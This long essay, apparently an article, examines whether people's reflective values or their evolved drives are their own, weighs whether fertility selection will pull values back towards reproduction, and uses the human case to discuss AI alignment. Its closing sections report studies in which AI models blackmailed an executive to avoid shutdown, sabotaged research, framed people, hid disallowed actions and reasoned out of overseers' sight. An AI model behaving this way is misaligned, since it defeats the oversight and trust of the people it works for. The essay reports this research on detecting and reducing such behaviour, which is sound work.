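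One objection is that Huck, like an addict, might say he can't help himself. *Unprincipled Virtue*, Metapsychology's review of a later book by Arpaly, describes this as a worry about autonomy. Comparing Huck with a kleptomaniac suggests an answer. A kleptomaniac wants to steal no matter who the owner is or what the owner has done for him. Huck's reluctance depends on who Jim is and how Jim has treated him, so it is connected with much else in his mind.

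Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that the novel, read carefully, does not support the lesson Arpaly draws from it. The last part of the novel is especially awkward for her reading, because Huck's deep concern for Jim is harder to believe in when he goes along with Tom Sawyer's scheme, which turns Jim's rescue into a long and needless adventure. But the philosophical point doesn't depend on the novel, since anyone brought up on cruel principles who is steadily kinder than those principles allow would illustrate it equally well.

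The engineer's longing may well be deep in this sense. It affects which friends she visits, what she notices in the street, and how she feels on her birthday. Her ambition is deep too, and the two conflict, so neither is perfectly integrated and both are hers to a considerable degree. The longing would still be hers if she told everyone it was only biology. Her approval still matters, because a judgement she has held for years is itself a deep part of her, and any desire that conflicts with it is less well integrated for that reason. But withholding approval doesn't by itself stop a desire from being hers. Arpaly and Schroeder designed the theory to explain praise and blame for actions, so applying it to a longing she never acts on extends it somewhat.

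### The robot that inspects its goals

Stanovich (2004), in *The Robot's Rebellion*, approaches the same question through evolution. He adopts Dawkins's picture of people as vehicles for their genes, which are called *replicators* because they get copied. People want to live and be happy, and what makes a gene more common can be bad for them. Stanovich adds that people do not preserve themselves by having children, since they share only one thirty-second of their genes with the fifth generation.

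He compares genes to the engineers of a Mars rover to explain how a vehicle could come to have goals of its own. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone on Earth to steer the rover, so the engineers had to give it some general goals and enough flexibility to work out the rest. The genes of a bacterium may fix its response to each situation, but this would not work for a long-lived animal in a changing world. Humans have both kinds of control. Fast automatic systems produce hunger, thirst and sexual arousal, while a slower "analytic system" reasons about new problems and can override the automatic systems.

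Stanovich thinks people escape from their genes by using the analytic system to judge their goals as well as to pursue them. In a review for Metapsychology, Sven Walter gives the example of someone who wants another slice of chocolate cake and asks whether they should want to want it. This is Frankfurt's question again, but now there is an evolutionary reason to ask it, because a craving that helped the eater's genes may not be good for the eater.

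Overruling an appetite is not enough, because what replaces it may be no better. Memes are replicators too, and the belief that martyrs go to paradise may win many converts even after its first believers have died. Stanovich therefore does not always side with thought against feeling. In his example, Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim came from the automatic systems and his guilt came from memes he had absorbed without examining them, and the sympathy was the better guide.

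So the engineer should not trust her ambition just because it involves more thought than her longing for a child. She may have picked up the ambition from a profession that benefits when people never take leave. She also should not distrust the longing just because it helped her ancestors to reproduce, since having a child might make her very happy.

But she has to judge both desires by some standard, and her standards also came from her genes or from other people. If a desire is suspect because it was inherited or copied, so is the standard. Stanovich accepts that there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge memes. According to Blackmore's review of the book, his answer is a kind of bootstrapping, in which people gradually restructure their goals and try to make them fit together. The philosopher Otto Neurath had compared revising knowledge to rebuilding a ship at sea, where the sailors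 can replace any plank but must stand on the others while they do it.

The engineer, for example, might have learned at her first firm that a serious engineer never turns down a big project. She asks whether she would apply that rule to a colleague with a sick parent, decides that it would be unfair, and drops it. Some years later she questions her idea of fairness, which she got from her parents, and tests it against how she has seen people on site treat one another. She always relies on something she has inherited or copied, but she can come to examine any single standard.

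Walter thinks that Stanovich sometimes relies too heavily on analysis. According to Walter, people who make a common mistake about probability need a class in probability theory, because exercising their analytical skills won't correct it. This criticism is fair, but it also helps Stanovich with his problem, because it shows that a standard can be good even if it comes from somebody else. People copy probability theory from teachers and textbooks, and it makes them better at spotting errors in their other beliefs.

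Piecemeal testing does not guarantee a single result. Two engineers with the same two desires might start from slightly different standards and examine everything equally honestly, yet one might end up with no children and the other with three. Each engineer's goals would be consistent, and neither would have made a mistake that the method could detect.

### Is there anyone to rebel?

Blackmore agrees with most of this but thinks Stanovich stops too soon. He himself says that no "I" in the brain is aware of everything and controls everything, and she ended her own book on memes with the words "there is no one to rebel". She asks why, in that case, all this reasoning should serve the vehicle's interests. Someone might instead argue that human vehicles are a scourge and put the whole ecosystem first, want human genes to survive for as long as possible, or believe that the memes of great science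 and literature matter more than any genes or vehicles.

The suggestion about science and literature is a problem for anyone who says that civilisation is "us". Stanovich wants to protect people from ideas that harm those who hold them. If the engineer wrecked her health for the barriers, he would have to ask whether she was serving a meme at her own expense. A person could value civilisation so much that she served it against her own interests.

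Blackmore's objection rules out an inner ruler who stands apart from every inherited and copied motive and chooses among them, but the engineer's reflection did not require one. A town council can rewrite its standing orders by following the existing ones, although no councillor stands above the council. Similarly, when the engineer drops her old firm's rule, some of her goals and beliefs lead her to change another, and all of them are hers in the ordinary sense. Nor does everything in her mind come from genes or memes. She knows what it is like to watch one of her own barriers hold through a storm because she was there, and she could not have copied that from anyone.

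Blackmore is right, though, that biology gives no reason to prefer the vehicle. It is a fact that people have interests of their own, but if the engineer thinks those interests should come before her genes or the barriers, that is another of her values, and she must defend it like the rest.

The table applies each account to her, on the assumption that she has thought carefully and sees real value in having a child.

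| Account | Is the career hers? | Is the longing hers? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt in 1971 | Yes, because she wants it to move her | Less so, because she wants it not to |
| Watson | Yes, because she judges it best | Yes, though she ranks its object lower |
| Frankfurt later | Yes, if she is settled in it | Yes, if she is ambivalent; otherwise uncertain |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Yes, to the extent that it is deep | Yes, for the same reason, even if she disowns it |
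| Stanovich | Yes, if it survives testing | Yes, if it survives testing |
| Blackmore | No inner self exists to own it | No inner self exists to own it |

Apart from Blackmore, nearly all of them count the career as hers, and they disagree mostly about the longing. Approving of a desire after careful thought does a good deal to make it one's own, as long as nobody has manipulated the person into approving. But this doesn't imply that a desire she declines to act on belongs to something else.

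### What onlookers call the true self

Many people will feel sure, before hearing any theory, that one of the two desires shows who the engineer really is. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied such intuitions by asking about characters whose behaviour had changed. They found that people tend to see another person's "true self" in whatever they themselves consider good.

In the first study, 130 people read short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed. In one version a neglectful father might become a devoted one, and the other version reversed the change. Some changes were morally neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. For each change, people chose whether it came from the character's true self (the deepest and most essential part of him), from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. They chose the true self more often when the character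 had become better.

The second study, with 201 people, tested whether this depended on the onlooker's own values. Some characters changed in ways that liberals tend to approve of, such as from sexist to egalitarian, and others in ways that conservatives tend to approve of, such as from unpatriotic to patriotic. Liberals and conservatives each saw the true self more in the changes that suited their own politics, though the difference was small.

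Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. On average, people attributed 2.72 of four changes for the better to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four changes for the worse and 1.46 of four neutral ones. The political effect, based on average ratings on a nine-point scale of how far a change came from the true self, was much larger than in the original.

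| | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

This is only a tendency, since people still attributed slightly more than half of the changes for the worse to the true self. One story showed the reverse, with about 59 per cent choosing the true self when a boss became worse and only 44 per cent when a boss became better. The stories were also brief and the changes abrupt, which confused some participants.

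In a third study, Newman and colleagues found that people's judgments about the true self did not depend on whether the good impulse was a belief or a feeling. For example, when a man believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men, liberals tend to find his true self in the attraction and conservatives in the belief. If people ordinarily identified the true self with what a person believes on reflection, both groups should have chosen the belief.

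Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, uses this to challenge Frankfurt's most famous example. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and most people think the craving is not part of her true self. In a second version, heroin disgusts her, and she wishes it didn't because all her friends use it. She rejects the disgust just as firmly, but people tend to think it is part of her true self. Knobe concludes that the original intuition came from the badness of heroin, not from Sandra's second-order desires.

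To remove that influence, Knobe describes a student choosing between two equally good subjects. She is drawn to one and stays up at night reading about it, but on reflection she always concludes that she should study the other. Knobe says most people think the unreflective attraction is closer to her true self. The engineer's case is similar, except that few people are neutral about children. If the pattern holds, many onlookers would say that her longing for a child reflects who she really is, and those who care most about engineering would be the most likely to disagree.

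These findings make it unsafe to argue from the feeling that reason and science are the real "us" while lust and hunger are relics. A writer who admires science would probably have that feeling whether or not it was correct, and one who thought family was the best thing in life would feel just as sure of the opposite. The true self described in the experiments also doesn't separate reflection from drives. People include in it whatever they think is good, which would usually mean including a parent's love, though it is a drive, and excluding a plan for a massacre, however carefully considered.

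Frankfurt and Watson can fairly reply that they were not trying to describe the opinions of onlookers. The engineer has to decide what to do, and she cannot do that by asking strangers which desire they prefer. But she may share their bias. Lee and Feldman also asked people to rate true selves from 0 to 100 for moral goodness and for moral badness. The average ratings were 83 and 15 for people's own true selves, and 72 and 27 for the average person's. For Watson, though, the link between what the engineer thinks good and what she counts as herself is hardly a bias, because her judgements of what is good are the standpoint from which she acts. Other people make a mistake when they put their values in place of hers.

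This removes much of the support for the claim that civilisation is "us" and the drives are not. The second gap does not depend on that claim, because we can describe the gap without deciding which side of it is really the engineer. She can truthfully say that she longs for a child and that she judges the barriers a better use of her life. If she adds that the real her wants the barriers, she is probably repeating that she thinks they are better.

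## Will selection pull human values back towards reproduction?

The engineer may be right that working on flood barriers is a better use of her life than raising a child. But people learn many of their values from their parents, and she will have no children to learn this one from her. If people who share her judgment usually have fewer children than people who don't, it could become rarer with each generation even if nobody ever found a mistake in it.

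The economist Robin Hanson predicts in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that after enough further evolution, our descendants will no longer rely on many separate desires, and will know plainly that they value having more descendants. A creature with one explicit goal can work out how to achieve it in environments its ancestors never encountered.

The forager model of Samuelson and Swinkels gives this some support, since a separate pleasure in eating helps the forager only because he misreads clues. If later generations understand their circumstances much better than foragers did, separate drives will lose some of their advantage.

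Hanson doesn't think institutions would change the outcome. If a government decided who could have children, selection would favour people who were good at winning its approval, and they would want that approval as a means to having children. Selection would also work against civic virtue. Someone who builds a useful bridge and has fewer children as a result helps everyone now, but leaves fewer people later who are inclined to build bridges.

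This last step assumes that people get the inclination mostly from their parents, but engineers also train other people's children. Hanson answers that an idea can spread for a while and still decline later. If the colour purple becomes popular, but the people and habits that promote it reproduce less than their rivals, purple will eventually decline with them. That is true if the supply of recruits runs out, which depends largely on where the recruits come from.

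Hanson sees no escape except stopping evolution or slowing it drastically, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. Hanson expects such a society to decay slowly and thinks the escape is not worth it. According to a note added the same day, there may be several stable outcomes, and in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values, though perhaps not for long.

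### Bostrom's hobbyists

Selection could raise birth rates without giving anyone an explicit wish for descendants. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes human nature as in an "evolutionary disequilibrium" because our dispositions do not suit modern conditions. If technology and society stayed as they are, people might come to want reproductive success directly, as Hanson predicts, or they might acquire an instinctive aversion to birth control, like the fear of pills that Pinker imagined. A culture of large families might also spread faster than any gene.

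Bostrom worries more about what people enjoy for its own sake, including humour, love, art, sex, scientific discovery and parenting. The dispositions behind these activities helped our ancestors reproduce, but in the future the fittest way to live might be to do dull, repetitive work without a break. Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves almost instantly. A mind that only worked could make more copies of itself than one that stopped to play music. Even if the music lovers never died out, they would hold a shrinking share of the world's resources.

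Bostrom fears losing both drives and reflective values. In his scenario, competition eliminates sex and parenting along with philosophy, rather than returning people to their drives at the expense of civilisation.

Play and music might survive as hard-to-fake signals of ability, as the peacock's tail has. Bostrom doubts this because minds that copy themselves do not need to attract mates, and an auditor could certify their abilities more efficiently than a performance could. He proposes changing which ways of life succeed, for example by taxing minds that only work and subsidising the others. A single country that did this would fall behind its rivals, so he thinks it would take a "singleton", a world order with one highest decision-making power. Unlike Hanson, he thinks a singleton could leave plenty of room for experiment.

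Bostrom argues only that we are not justified in assuming this won't happen; he does not predict that it will. His scenario depends on minds whose numbers can double within days. Human generations take about thirty years, so the effect of selection in humans depends on how strongly family size passes from parents to children.

### Do large families run in families?

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, think fertility is heritable enough to change the world's population this century. *Heritability* is the proportion of a trait's variation within a particular population that genetic differences account for. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of fertility rose from close to zero to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 as families became smaller. Once people can choose how many children to have, inherited differences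 between them have more effect on family size. Most modern estimates lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3.

The model uses the fact that the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. Suppose three women have no children, one child and five children. They average two each, but five of the six children have the same mother, so the average child comes from a family with 4.3 children. If daughters had as many children as their mothers did, the next generation would average 4.3 each. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by only 30 per cent of the difference, from 2 to 2.7. Geneticists use the same equation to predict how a trait will respond to selective breeding.

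Real family sizes vary less than this. Collins and Page assume a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If women have *f* children on average, the average child then comes from a family of (*f*² + *f*) / *f* = *f* + 1. That is one more than the average woman has, whatever the value of *f*, so the model adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per woman in each generation, or 0.05 in each five-year step.

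Collins and Page apply this rule to countries where fertility has already fallen, and keep the United Nations' method for the rest. These are their median projections for the end of the century.

| | UN method | With heritability |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility rate | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| European fertility rate | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| European population | 660 million | About 800 million |

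The yearly gain in this model does not depend on how large families already are, so it never slows down. After ten generations, women would have three more children each, and after a hundred generations, thirty more. Nobody would use the model to predict that far ahead, but its unlimited growth shows that it leaves out a lot.

It also fits recent history badly. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, looked at 27 countries with good records where the average number of children women had over their lifetimes had fallen below 1.9. The average had not risen above two again in any of them. The world's fertility rate, about 2.25 in 2024, is already close to the level that Collins and Page projected for 2100. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, still find no rebound and conclude that lasting low fertility is likely.

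Collins and Page assume that no new way of life will push birth rates down further, though they accept that one might. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility lasts only if new small-family lifestyles keep appearing. Each one lowers the birth rate until the descendants of people who resist it have multiplied. Selection thus pushes birth rates up while cultural change pushes them down, and over the past century cultural change has had the larger effect.

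*Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition* (Vogl, 2020) measured how much selection raises fertility, using data on mothers and daughters from 40 developing countries. It compared average fertility with what it would have been if every woman's parents had had the same number of children. In populations with fewer than three children per woman, the difference was about 4 per cent. For a population that averages 2.5 children per woman, this is 0.1 of a child, a third of the amount that Collins and Page's model adds per generation. Vogl's figure covers every way daughters come to resemble their mothers, including genes, upbringing and schooling.

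Vogl found that the link between mothers' and daughters' family sizes strengthened as fertility fell, so selection towards reproduction may grow stronger. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports the opposite trend in France, where the link was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s.

### Would people want more children?

*Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023) gives a good reason to expect that if selection raises birth rates, it will also change people's values. With reliable contraception, the number of children people have depends much more on how much they want them, so selection should already be strengthening that desire. Statistics for whole countries or religions might not show this, because other influences could be lowering everyone's fertility faster than selection raises it.

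The genetic evidence so far suggests that genes influence how many children people have at least partly through the body and the timing of reproduction. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports that a search among 785,604 Europeans found 43 regions of the genome linked to childlessness or number of children. These regions were also associated with age at puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis and age at menopause, among other things. A variant that delays menopause could spread without increasing anyone's desire for children.

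In UK Biobank, a large British health study, *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* found that genetic variants associated with more education tended to go with fewer children (a correlation of −0.35) and a later first birth (0.81). Selection in that population may therefore favour starting a family early, whatever people think of parenthood. But *Using Polygenic Scores in Social Science Research* found that scores based on known genetic variants explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in childlessness, while social factors such as marriage, education and religion explained between 19 and 46 per cent. These scores capture only part of the genetic influence, but so far they give no sign that an inherited desire for children will soon outweigh all other influences.

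### Two groups and the children who leave

Religions and ways of life can also pass from parents to children, and a religious group can grow much faster than a gene spreads through a whole population. Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, simulated this and found that groups with many children and few members who leave make up a growing share of the population until the total population grows again. Geruso and Spears, who had earlier worked on the mathematics with colleagues, reply that the children must stay in the group for large families to have this effect.

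A model with two groups shows why. Suppose 99 per cent of a population has 1.6 children per woman and the other 1 per cent has 4, with replacement at 2.1. In each generation, the majority shrinks to 1.6 / 2.1 = 76 per cent of its previous size, while the minority grows to 4 / 2.1 = 190 per cent. If every child stays in the parents' group, the ratio of minority to majority grows 2.5 times per generation. Since 2.5⁵ is about 98, the groups are roughly equal after five generations, or about 150 years. The total population falls by more than half in the first four generations, then recovers and passes its original size in the seventh.

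Now suppose half of the minority's children join the majority when they grow up and have families of the majority's size. Each woman in the minority still has four children, but only two of them remain in the group. That is below 2.1, so the minority shrinks by about 5 per cent per generation. At first the majority shrinks faster, even though it gains the leavers, so the minority's share rises. Let *r* be the majority's size divided by the minority's. In the next generation, *r* becomes (1.6*r* + 2) / 2, or 0.8*r* + 1. It settles at 5, when the minority makes up one sixth of the total and both groups shrink at the same rate.

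Selection depends on how many of a woman's children go on to have large families themselves. In this model, that is the number of children she has multiplied by the proportion who stay.

| Minority children who stay | Change in minority's size per generation | Minority's eventual share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +90% | Almost everyone |
| 80% | +52% | Two thirds |
| 60% | +14% | One third |
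| 50% | −5% | One sixth |
| 40% | −24% | Almost no one |

With 60 per cent retention, the whole population eventually grows, yet two thirds of it still belongs to the group with small families, because children from the minority keep joining that group. So a way of life that lowers its followers' fertility can last indefinitely, and even expand, if enough children from elsewhere keep adopting it. Monasteries have lasted for centuries in this way without monks having children.

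A minority whose women have four children each must keep 52.5 per cent of those children to avoid shrinking. With six children each, it must keep 35 per cent, and with 2.5, 84 per cent. Geruso and Spears point out that "high fertility" once meant six children and now means about 2.5, and that it may soon mean 1.8, when a minority would shrink even if it kept every child. They divided women in India into sixteen groups by education, region, religion and urban or rural residence, and found that fertility was falling in all sixteen.

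Some groups have resisted the decline in fertility. Palladium's *Industrial Civilization Needs a Biological Future* gives a fertility rate of 7.14 for American women who speak Pennsylvania Dutch, the language of the Amish, and have no telephone. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that fertility in Israel has stayed near three, although all five forecasting methods it compares, starting from 2006, predicted a decline. In Taiwan and Hong Kong, most of the methods predicted a recovery that did not come.

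The two-group model also treats someone who leaves the minority as if she had been born in the majority. This is reasonable for a religion but not for genes. If the minority had large families partly because of an inherited longing for children, daughters who left would bring that longing into the majority, whose fertility would slowly rise. Poor retention can therefore stop a culture from taking over without stopping genetic selection.

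However, selection might take a very long time to pull human values back towards reproduction. Geruso and Spears cite simulations by Warren in which a small group with very high fertility took about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. They calculate that if fertility everywhere settled at the recent American rate of 1.66 children per woman, births would fall below 10 million a year by 2445, compared with about 140 million in 2022.

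Hanson has also come to doubt that selection will reverse the decline soon. *How Long Will Population Fall?* notes that no such reversal was apparent during the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires. Even if the Amish replaced everybody else, Hanson would expect their culture to drift too. In a comment, a co-author of the heritability paper replied that anyone who expects a permanent decline must explain how culture can keep cancelling the effect of selection, which accumulates. That is a fair point, but culture could do so for centuries if new attractions and new demands on people's time kept appearing.

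### Does civilisation give its admirers a reason to have children?

Even without selection changing their values, people who value technological civilisation can conclude that they ought to have children, because a civilisation without people would end. *Industrial Civilization Needs a Biological Future* makes this argument. It says that people have instincts for sex and even for parenting, but "seemingly not for reproduction as such", so having children becomes an ideological choice in an advanced society. It argues that if people who care about industry and science do not have children, groups that reject both will inherit the world.

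Geruso and Spears explain why population size matters. A large population allows people to specialise, so it can support molecular biologists as well as farmers. It also produces more ideas, which everyone can use without using them up. Some costs are the same however many people share them. If an asteroid were on course to hit the Earth, a 0.1 per cent tax on ten billion people would raise more money to deflect it than a 50 per cent tax on ten million equally rich people.

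Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois are less worried. In a commentary summarised by the research institute IIASA, they argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they may concern different periods. A country with 1.7 children per woman might prosper for several generations by educating each child better. But if the whole world stays below replacement, the population will eventually become too small for any amount of schooling to compensate.

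The reason to want more births is therefore sound, as long as civilisation continues to need human workers. (Geruso and Spears allow that machines might take over the work, but would not count on it happening in time.) But this does not mean that any particular admirer of civilisation should have a child. The engineer's child would be one of more than a hundred million born that year, while her barriers may protect a town in which thousands of children grow up. She would also bear much of the burden of raising the child, while strangers would get much of the benefit, which economists call an *externality*. She could instead vote for better childcare, pay taxes towards it, or look after her sister's baby at weekends.

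Palladium's conclusion also assumes that civilisation's supporters must come mostly from its present supporters' families. The article's own figures give reason to doubt this. The fertility of immigrant women in the United States fell from 2.75 in 2008 to 2.02 in 2019, which the article treats as a sign of assimilation. If newcomers adopt their neighbours' family size so readily, they can presumably take up engineering too. As in the two-group model, the supporters need somebody to have children and need to attract enough of those children.

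The engineer might still be persuaded that she should have a child. She would then both long for a child and believe, on reflection, that she should have one. People who reasoned like her would also leave more descendants than other admirers of civilisation, so this version of the value would be more likely to last. It might be one of the stable outcomes Hanson mentions, in which reproduction and another value support each other.

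But the aims of sustaining civilisation and reproducing would only partly overlap. If civilisation needs a steady population, people who value it have reason to want about 2.1 children per woman, whereas the Uppsala study suggests that far more would maximise fitness. They would also have as much reason to adopt a child and teach her physics as to have one of their own, although only their own child would add to their fitness. And if machines could one day maintain the laboratories and law courts, people would still want children even though civilisation no longer needed them to have any.

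A couple who had a daughter because the world needs physicists would probably soon care far more about her than about physics. If she became a goat farmer, raised six children and never studied physics, the couple would have done nothing for physics, but they would still have enjoyed bringing her up and would have more grandchildren than most physicists do.

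## For whom is the divergence a failure, and what does it say about AI?

In terms of evolutionary fitness, a goat farmer with six children has done far better than a physicist with none. The physicist can accept this and still count his life a success if his physics went well, because he was never trying to leave as many descendants as possible.

Writers on AI alignment often use the same facts as a warning. They are themselves products of evolution, and most of them are glad of how it turned out, but with AI they are the ones running the process. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes an argument that takes the maker's side. It says that human beings became clever enough to work out what would spread their genes but invented condoms instead, and that they will "fight you if you try to remove their enjoyment of good food".

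Few readers side with the "you" in that sentence. But if AI systems are the ones fighting, the "you" is whoever built them. People who build AI are in the position that natural selection was in with humans, except that they care about the result. Humans diverged from what selection favoured, and the builders hope their AI systems will not diverge in the same way from what they intend.

Someone can welcome the human departure from biological drives and dread a machine's departure from its makers without applying a double standard, because they can judge both by human values. They would be inconsistent only if they welcomed the human departure because they thought it good for creatures to break with whatever made them.

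### From Oreos to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely heavily on the human case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares gave a short version on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, but the small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large once they could make Oreos and Doritos. Soares expects that the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't last either.

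AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains how the book applies its example of food to AI. Developers cannot directly give a system a desire to help people, so they train it on outward signs, such as people's expressed approval of its answers. A system with more power than it had in training might get the most approval by drugging people. Training could also give it a stranger preference, best satisfied by something as different from human flourishing as the artificial sweetener sucralose is from sugar.

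The book also claims that nobody could have predicted the details. An observer who knew what the human body needs might have expected people to love raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but would hardly have thought of ice cream. Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases this as the claim that selection or training tells us little about what a mind will want in other conditions. But selection does tell us a fair amount about why people want ice cream, which is also full of fat and sugar. Sucralose supports the book's claim better. Someone who predicted that people would want sweet things would have been right about the taste, but wrong if they assumed it would come with energy.

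Yudkowsky has also argued that a long record of good behaviour is not very reassuring. In a passage quoted in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he says that people broke with fitness only once they had far more advanced technology, not when they took up farming some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Kaj Sotala disputes this history because foragers also limited the size of their families. Even so, the Uppsala study suggests that doing so now leaves people with fewer descendants, whatever its effect on foragers.

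Some critics deny that the human case was a failure. Cannell, for example, points to the size of the human population. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the idea that people care about passing on some of their traits but not about their genes, since the two are equivalent for evolution. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* suggests that selection in its broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, with or without genes. That definition offers no reassurance about AI, because a machine civilisation that replaced humanity and lasted a billion years would also count as a success.

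### Is training more like a childhood?

Steven Byrnes thinks the usual analogy compares AI training with the wrong process. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's) describes that analogy, with natural selection as the outer optimiser and the brain as the inner one.

But a brain also learns, and in Byrnes's model an adult's particular goals come from a lifetime of learning from inborn rewards. Similarly, people who build AI write a learning procedure and choose what to reward, and the system acquires the rest in training. So training corresponds to a childhood, and the engineers' design work corresponds to evolution.

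Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, uses this comparison to argue against the ice cream example. A girl who tastes ice cream and then wants more has learned normally from her inborn rewards. A developer would make the corresponding mistake by rewarding a system for something they didn't want, and could correct it by changing the reward. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so evolution could not reward them for pursuing it, whereas modern AI systems are exposed to human values directly during training.

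Understanding a concept is not enough to make someone care about it. Biology students learn what inclusive fitness is, but few adopt it as an aim. However, nobody rewarded them for pursuing it while their tastes were forming, which is when Pope thinks rewards would have mattered. Religious communities that teach children to want large families come closer to testing this. Adults explain the aim for eighteen years, praise the children who share it and correct those who don't, and some of the children still leave.

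In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about these disagreements, a pessimist called Doomimir replies that evolution is our only example of an outer process producing a general intelligence. He accepts that it differs from *gradient descent*, the method that adjusts a neural network's settings step by step to improve its results, but he thinks the lesson still holds. Having only one example is a good reason to study it closely, but also to be cautious, because one example cannot show which of its features produced the outcome.

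*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives a reply that doesn't depend on evolution. A capable system tends to correct its own incompetence, because it can see when its plans fail to achieve its aims. It has no similar reason to correct aims that differ from its makers' aims. For example, a system that pursues approval instead of honesty may do so very successfully, and none of its plans will fail because of the difference, so somebody else has to notice it.

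### What developers can see and correct

Developers can watch for such differences, which natural selection could not do. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to the work of a breeder, who has a purpose and chooses which animals will reproduce. Sotala adds that a breeder, unlike the changing conditions that acted on the peppered moths, can keep selecting for the same trait. A developer who wants a program to classify pictures correctly will reward correct classification throughout training.

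But breeders can select only for what they see. Someone who breeds guard dogs for calmness in the kennel may learn little about how they will behave in a crowd. *Broadening the training set for alignment* makes the same point about a network that learns to recognise forks. Recognising a new fork of a familiar design from a familiar angle is easy, but recognising a two-tined wooden fork from below, through a glass table, is much harder. The article says that training a chatbot and hoping its good behaviour will carry over to running the world belongs with the harder case.

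Developers can also state what they are aiming for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and is central to their training. In it, Anthropic says that Claude might not always live up to this description, and promises to be open about the differences.

But inspection may be getting harder. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports growing concern at Anthropic that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. AI systems have also tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to examine a model's internal activity directly. Nobody could have examined ancestral humans this way on behalf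 of natural selection, so AI developers have an advantage, but how much it helps depends on how well the methods work.

### Teaching reasons as well as rules

A study from May 2026 gives some support to each side. Researchers had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas and found that some behaved very badly. In one story, a model with access to a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

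Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in the models' safety training. For Claude 4, that training had consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user, which had been enough for chatbots, but developers had begun to use models as agents that send emails and operate other tools. The researchers suggest that in situations the training did not cover, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits Soares's account of Oreos rather well, because a weakness in the training began to matter when the systems could do more.

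The researchers then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on three dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training material in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
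| Refusals with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More refusals with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of refusing had little effect by themselves, although they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons made them far more effective. The advice worked as well as the largest set of refusals with one twenty-eighth of the material, even though the AI in those conversations faced no dilemma of its own. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent.

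The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training did include dilemmas like those in the test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, a difference the blackmail test alone would not have shown.

The plain refusals had only a weak effect, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that a system trained to do something may not do it in other situations. The success of the advice supports Pope, because it suggests that a model which already has moral concepts can apply what it learns about other people's dilemmas to its own conduct. Evolution had no comparable way of giving humans reasons to value descendants.

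Neither result shows what happens when a system gains much more power than it had in training, which is the part of the human story that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests miss. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed than when asked what they themselves believed. The difference remained even in Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can learn to describe a character without fully adopting it.

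By December, Lindsey was writing that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training material and found a few whose effects generalised surprisingly well. It is also unclear how long improvements last. In the May study, the improvements from training on the constitution survived further training on tasks designed to prevent harm. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* did not test whether its improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.

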